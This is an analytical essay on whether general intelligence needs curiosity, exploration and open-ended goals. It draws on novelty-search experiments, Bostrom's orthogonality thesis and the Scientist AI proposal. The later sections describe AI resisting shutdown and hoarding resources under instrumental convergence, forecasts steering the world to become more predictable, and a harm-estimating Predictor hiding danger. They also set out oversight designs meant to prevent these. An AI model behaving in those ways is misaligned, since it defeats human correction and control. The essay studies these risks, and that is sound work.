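- **Experts' preferences.** These are close to what people mean by taste, but they are expensive and noisy. After all the filtering, Baig and colleagues had 92 pairs, whereas training a model may take many thousands of examples.
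- **Reviewers' scores.** Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals based on conference submissions, with reviewers' ratings of how sound each was. Soundness is easier to judge than importance, and a sound study can still answer a question nobody has.
- **Citations.** *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest. They did badly, but its creators suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of taste. A model trained on it might learn to follow fashion.
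- **Automatic reviewers.** These are cheap enough for training, but *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the one it used can't be trusted in isolation.
- **Experimental results.** OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes, asks a model how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results by seven academics.

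Experimental results have the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion, but predicting them is only part of choosing an experiment. If a model is rightly 95 percent sure of the outcome, running the experiment will resolve only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit when the odds are even. A model rewarded only for accurate predictions would do best by choosing experiments whose results it can already predict, and those aren't worth running.

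Hughes and colleagues suggest building a "proxy observer" into the system to represent the people its output should interest. The observer steers the system towards output those people would find novel and learnable. This resembles the curiosity rewards used for game-playing agents, except that it depends on the observer's learning progress rather than the agent's.

They also restate their definition in terms of compression, which suggests a possible score for new concepts in mathematics. Suppose a 200-symbol definition shortens each of 50 existing proofs by 30 symbols, removing 1,500 symbols in total. A computer could calculate that score, though shorter proofs aren't always easier to understand.

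Any such score, calculated from existing proofs, would have underrated Bessis's definitions, because much of their value came from later work, including his own proof of the conjecture. Human mathematicians can take years to find out whether a definition is fruitful. A system that proves theorems in hours could try a new definition on a thousand open problems much faster, and the number it then solved might be a usable signal of the definition's value.

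## Whether general intelligence requires these capacities

Even if developers find a way to train a model's taste in questions, the model might not need that taste to be generally intelligent. Premise 4, that a general system needs curiosity, learning from exploration and open-ended goals, could mean that a system needs them to *become* general or that it needs them to *be* general. An arch needs a wooden frame during construction but stands without one afterwards. Evidence that curiosity helped to produce an intelligence may likewise be weak evidence that the finished intelligence has to be curious.

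### The argument from stepping stones

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a finger trap to explain how aiming at a goal can prevent someone from reaching it. The trap is a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. A search program usually keeps whatever gets closer to its objective, so it would discard the push. Lehman and Stanley call such problems "deceptive" and the intermediate results that lead to a solution "stepping stones".

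They tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary program repeatedly copied the highest-scoring networks with random changes. One version of the program scored robots by how close to the goal they finished. The other ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots, including earlier ones.

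Suppose the robots start 10 metres from the goal (the distances here are invented). One corridor leads to a dead end 3 metres from the goal, and the only open route first leads away to a point 14 metres from it. The goal-based program ranks any robot in the dead end above the first robot that tries the open route. Once several robots have finished in the dead end, the novelty-based program ranks the robot on the open route higher, because finishing in the dead end is no longer new.

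On the harder of two mazes, the goal-based search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and the novelty search in 39. Selecting networks at random succeeded in 4, so measuring the distance to the goal did not help. Both searches always solved the easier maze, but the novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

Novelty search rarely succeeded after Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. It solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and goal-based search did so in 2. A robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering across the empty ground outside, without learning anything about the maze. Rewarding novelty had worked because the walls left few easy ways to be novel. It is also not the only way to solve deceptive problems, since other researchers have done so by splitting one objective into several, with no explicit reward for variety.

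The maze results are good evidence that crudely pursuing an objective can fail. They are weaker evidence for premise 4, because only the program that produced the robots searched for novelty. The successful robots weren't curious themselves and typically drove straight through the maze to the goal.

The same is true of POET, a program that Hughes and colleagues describe. It evolves a set of environments together with an agent for each, and sometimes moves an agent to a different environment. Some agents master environments that direct training could not have taught them to handle, but the agents it produces are specialists.

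A system with a fixed goal also needn't search as blindly as the goal-based program did. It can recognise a dead end and, to reach its goal, try a route that at first leads away from it. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture dropped several constructions this way while working on a question it hadn't chosen. Lehman and Stanley would answer that planning a detour requires some idea of the stepping stones, which may be impossible to identify in advance for ambitious goals. This is a strong reason for a society or a research field to support work with no obvious use, but it doesn't show that every intelligent member of the field must do such work.

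### The argument from children

In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell writes that humans, like most other biological intelligences, are "active seekers of information". Cloos and colleagues cite a long line of research in which self-directed play helps children and animals acquire skills and learn cause and effect. Every general intelligence we know of developed this way, so it is reasonable to suspect that any other would have to.

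However, all humans share one basic design, so they amount to a single example. They also all sleep and have bodies, and we can't tell from one example which features are essential. Children also need curiosity for a reason that largely doesn't apply to language models. A child must gather most of her own experience, and would gather very little without an urge to explore. A model is given a record of what enormous numbers of people have already found out. Those people had to be curious to produce the record, but a model can learn from it without being curious itself.

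However, Hughes and colleagues point out that people seldom neatly record how ideas develop and inventions come about. They think it unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect, in advance, a dataset from which a system would learn to keep making discoveries indefinitely. A curious learner can find and fill some of the gaps in its knowledge. Developers can fill gaps for a model that isn't curious, but only the ones they know about.

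### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

A general agent will meet tasks that its makers never thought of. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) concludes from this that an agent must explore both to find good solutions within each environment and to find new environments to learn from, so that its abilities keep growing. The paper states that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration supports it.

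This is a very strong form of premise 4, but it depends partly on the paper's definition of general intelligence as intelligence that keeps becoming more general. Continual improvement does seem to require a continual supply of new things to learn. But a system that learned to do everything people can do and then stopped improving would not meet this definition, and most people would still call it generally intelligent, just as they would a retired engineer who has lost interest in new machines.

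Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman intelligence must be open-ended because it has to go beyond what people already know. They don't say the same of general intelligence. They treat open-endedness and the broad abilities of models trained on large datasets as independent dimensions, so on their account a system can be general without being open-ended. They count AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow, and the language models of 2024 as general but not open-ended.

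Unforeseen tasks are hard to handle without the ability to explore. A model can't have read what the lever on a newly built box does. If it can't find out by trying, it will fail at every task that depends on such facts, and those tasks count under most definitions of generality. Of the three capacities in premise 4, learning from exploration therefore has the strongest case for being necessary. The leading models have also shown this capacity in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

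An agent can wait to explore until a task arrives, and this is a mistake only when there will be no time later. Suppose a workshop has ten unfamiliar machines, each of which takes five minutes to understand, and a fire leaves one minute to find the machine that pumps water. Only an agent that had already spent an idle hour examining the machines will be ready. Curiosity is an advantage here, though a cautious agent without it might also have examined the machines in case of fire.

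### Exploring only when it pays

That cautious agent treats information as a means, like the agent that tried an uncertain lever because it might pay more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects many kinds of intelligent agent to behave this way. He describes the standard measure of what a piece of information is worth:

value of information = expected result of the best decision with it − expected result of the best decision without it.

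In this model, information has no value if it could never change a decision, and it never has negative value because an agent can always ignore it. An agent could therefore investigate a great deal without valuing knowledge for its own sake, and would stop when learning more was no longer worth the effort. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

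Curiosity can stand in for this calculation when an agent can't carry it out. Someone who has never heard of bacteria can't work out the benefit of looking through a microscope, but an interest in new things might lead them to try it anyway. This doesn't make curiosity a requirement, because an agent could also spend a tenth of its time on things with no known use only because doing so has produced useful results before.

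### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom also argues, in his orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit in principle on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. For example, a superintelligent agent could care only about calculating the digits of pi. He lists scientific curiosity among the values that people associate with wisdom and that such an agent might lack.

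The thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One can use that skill for any end. He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who plans his life normally except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. His preference may be irrational, but he could be extremely good at getting what he prefers.

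Bostrom allows for two exceptions, but neither supports premise 4. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that wants to be stupid and can change itself may not stay intelligent for long.

If the thesis is right, high intelligence doesn't require curiosity as a final goal. It doesn't require goals that keep changing either, since the agent devoted to pi always has the same one. But the thesis doesn't show that an intelligence could do without final goals. It also concerns what is possible in principle, not what current training methods can produce.

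Someone who thinks that intelligence includes judging which ends are worth pursuing can object to the definition, and will regard the calculator of pi as brilliant but deficient. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, a defence of the thesis, accepts that "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" instead, meaning the ability to solve problems effectively. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but a critic can still say that general intelligence is more than efficiency.

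A user can also give a system its goals, and an instruction to look into anything odd can make an incurious system inquisitive. Such instructions helped only partly in the planted-solution and household-robot experiments. A system told to investigate can still lack the skill to do it well.

### Two advisers

To set aside the question of skill, suppose an adviser has read everything, reasons perfectly and answers any question superbly. It never asks questions of its own, and it is silent until someone speaks to it.

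A superb adviser must be able to ask for information when an answer depends on it. Suppose a woman wants to know why her boiler has failed, and the cause depends on eight yes-or-no facts that she hasn't mentioned. A complete answer would have to cover 2⁸ = 256 cases, so asking about the eight facts would be far quicker. The adviser in this case asks when it needs facts to answer a question, but never out of curiosity.

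"Any question" includes questions about what to investigate, such as what is most worth finding out about ageing, or which experiment would best distinguish between two theories of it. To answer every question superbly, the adviser would need to answer these superbly too, which requires excellent taste in problems.

Suppose the owner gives the same adviser a laboratory and tells it, "Find something worth knowing." It picks a subject, runs experiments and reports a discovery. Its abilities have not changed. The table compares the two cases under the definitions discussed earlier and two stricter ones.

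| Definition of general intelligence | Adviser that only answers | Adviser told to find something |
|---|---|---|
| Performance across all environments | Very high, if someone asks it at every turn what to do next | The same, unless the search distracts it from earning reward |
| Efficiency in acquiring skill | High only if it needs little experience to handle new kinds of question | The same, with a better chance to show it |
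| Performance and generality grid | General, if the questions cover most tasks | The same |
| Ten human abilities | General, if it matches a well-educated adult on all ten | The same |
| Speed and range of adaptation | Depends on how fast it learns new tasks | The same |
| Autonomous self-control required | Not general | General only if acting on a broad instruction counts as self-control |
| Continual growth in ability required | Not general, unless questions keep teaching it | General for as long as the search widens its abilities |

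The one-sentence instruction makes almost no difference under the first five definitions, but it may turn a narrow system into a general one under the last two. A defender of premise 4 can accept this and say that the instruction supplied the missing part. But the owner could add, "When you have finished, find something else, and never stop." The adviser would then keep choosing new subjects indefinitely, and an observer who hadn't heard the instruction would say that the adviser had open-ended goals.

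The defender's remaining objection, as with the workshop model, is that the adviser's goals aren't its own. But people don't choose to be born curious either, and parents and teachers shape what children become curious about. The objection is now about where the system's aims came from rather than what it can do. There may be good reasons to care about that, for example when deciding who deserves credit for a discovery, but it doesn't obviously affect how general an intelligence is.

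The silent adviser has a practical weakness, because it doesn't warn people about dangers they don't know to ask about. If a puddle is spreading towards a power strip and nobody in the house has seen it, nobody will ask the adviser, even though it could explain the danger perfectly. Warning people about things they haven't thought of is an ordinary human task, so a definition based on the range of tasks should count this as a failure. A standing instruction to report dangers would fix it, provided that the adviser can observe the room.

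### Moving the goalposts

Some observers suspect that critics raise these requirements only because AI has met the earlier ones. In September 2026, after the Navier–Stokes result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics grant that AI can do its latest feat, say that nobody ever denied it could, and promise to reconsider when it does something else. He recalls that twenty years earlier, cautious computer scientists would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment, and AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. He proposes judging the news of 2026 by the standards of 2006.

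The complaint has a long history and is known as the AI effect. People once thought that playing chess, recognising speech and reading printed text required intelligence, but once machines could do each of these, many people began to call it mere computation. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for example, critics said it had won by brute force. A well-known joke defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet, and the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that AI researchers are left with only the problems they haven't yet solved.

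Sceptics answer that a test is poor if a machine can pass it without the ability it is meant to measure. Mitchell gives the example of a neural network from 2018 that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions it had trained on. She also notes that people who write examinations for humans assume the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet.

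Both sides are sometimes right. To revise a test fairly, a critic should be able to explain what was wrong with it in a way that others can check, and should say in advance what would count as success next time. The objection about rulers meets this standard, because anyone can remove the rulers and see whether accuracy falls. The objection that "it's only computation" does not, because it would apply to any machine, whatever it did.

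The demand for curiosity meets this standard fairly well. Schmidhuber was building curious programs in 1990, so critics didn't invent the requirement to play down the theorems of 2026. Amayuelas and colleagues have also proposed tests that an agent could pass. When tested on learning rules by exploring, models failed almost completely in March 2026 but mostly succeeded by November. A critic who treated the March scores as proof of narrowness should count the November scores as evidence against it, rather than dismiss them and demand open-ended goals instead.

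Aaronson's main concern is whether AI will transform the world, and he thinks it plainly will. That conclusion doesn't depend on premise 4. A system with no curiosity could still put mathematicians out of work, so even if sceptics are right that today's models lack something, that alone is no reason to feel reassured.

### A scientist without goals

Some researchers hope that premise 4 is false, because they think giving a very capable system goals of its own would be dangerous. Bostrom explains why in a second thesis, instrumental convergence. Almost any final goal is easier to achieve if the agent continues to exist, keeps its goal and acquires resources, so agents with very different goals may all resist being switched off. A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the danger, because an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had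 made 32.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities averaged over the theories that fit. They define agency as a combination of intelligence, possible actions and the pursuit of goals, and they would keep the intelligence but withhold the other two. They state that the system would still have general intelligence, so their plan assumes that premise 4 is false, at least for goals.

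Training would fit the system to a fixed set of data, with no reward for anything that happens in the world. The system would also start afresh with each question, so it could not build a plan across conversations. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the approach as a bet that design can direct growing capability into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency.

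The plan still includes a form of curiosity. Given several rival theories, the Scientist AI would look for experiments with a high expected information gain, which some curious agents also maximise. It would assume that one theory is true, simulate an experiment's result and calculate how much that result would reveal. Repeating this for many theories and experiments would train a network to suggest informative experiments. People would then decide whether to carry them out, and the system would do the calculation behind curiosity without the tendency to act on it.

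One can object that useful inquiry consists of choosing actions. If people always run the experiment the system ranks first, they are carrying out its choices, and the system and the people together behave like an agent. Bengio and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that even a system that only answers questions can affect the world through its answers. An election forecast can change the result, and a system rewarded for long-term accuracy might favor answers that make the world more predictable. They also say that anyone could turn their system into an agent by feeding its answers and the resulting observations back into the next question.

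Some of the proposed remedies are technical. A user could ask who would win the election if nobody saw the forecast, which removes the benefit of using the forecast to influence the result. A second copy of the system could estimate whether releasing an answer or running an experiment would cause harm.

Keeping people in charge of experiments also slows research. Suppose an investigation takes 200 experiments of one second each. An agent can finish in under four minutes, but if a person spends five minutes approving each experiment, the work takes almost 17 hours. That delay hardly matters for a two-year drug trial, but it matters a great deal in software and mathematics, where companies compete on speed.

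A more detailed version of the plan therefore allows some agency but keeps it outside the model that makes predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a Predictor that only estimates probabilities, surrounded by ordinary code that people can inspect. The code controls what the system does, and the Predictor estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a system that proposes to install a software patch. Explicit rules then determine whether the action goes ahead, needs human approval or is replaced by a safer alternative.

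The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To do serious damage undetected, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would push it to do so. If errors were instead random, with an independent 50% chance of hiding the danger on each question, the chance of hiding it on 20 questions in a row would be about one in a million.

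The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, disasters that a single honest mistake could cause, or harm from the surrounding code. The last gap is important here because that code now chooses the actions. Bengio and colleagues also give only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for the crucial step of separating facts from claims. The system must record "the company said its product is safe" without recording as a fact that the product is safe.

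### The risks of open-ended systems

Hughes and colleagues take almost the opposite view of what to build, but they agree about many of the dangers. They want open-ended systems partly because they think people will need a continual supply of new solutions to manage the risks of powerful AI. They warn that open-ended search is an aggressive kind of exploration that becomes more dangerous when the system can act in the world as it searches. The system could invent things that are as useful for harm as for good, or learn a goal in training that makes it act wrongly in other situations.

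Human supervisors can't oversee inventions they don't understand, and the unreadable Riemann proof suggests how quickly they could reach that point. They may also find an open-ended system hard to steer. A developer who dislikes an ordinary agent's results can change its objective, but an open-ended system may have no definite objective to change, and its makers intend it to be unpredictable. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

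Hughes and colleagues also describe dangers that could arise even if every part of the system were safe. Markets and governments might react to a stream of inventions in ways that set off further reactions, as in a sudden stock market crash. Two systems that would each keep making discoveries on their own might interfere with each other until both stop. They conclude that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. The Scientist AI plan avoids some of these problems by leaving goals out, but it raises the same question about understanding, since people would still need to judge the experiments the system suggests.
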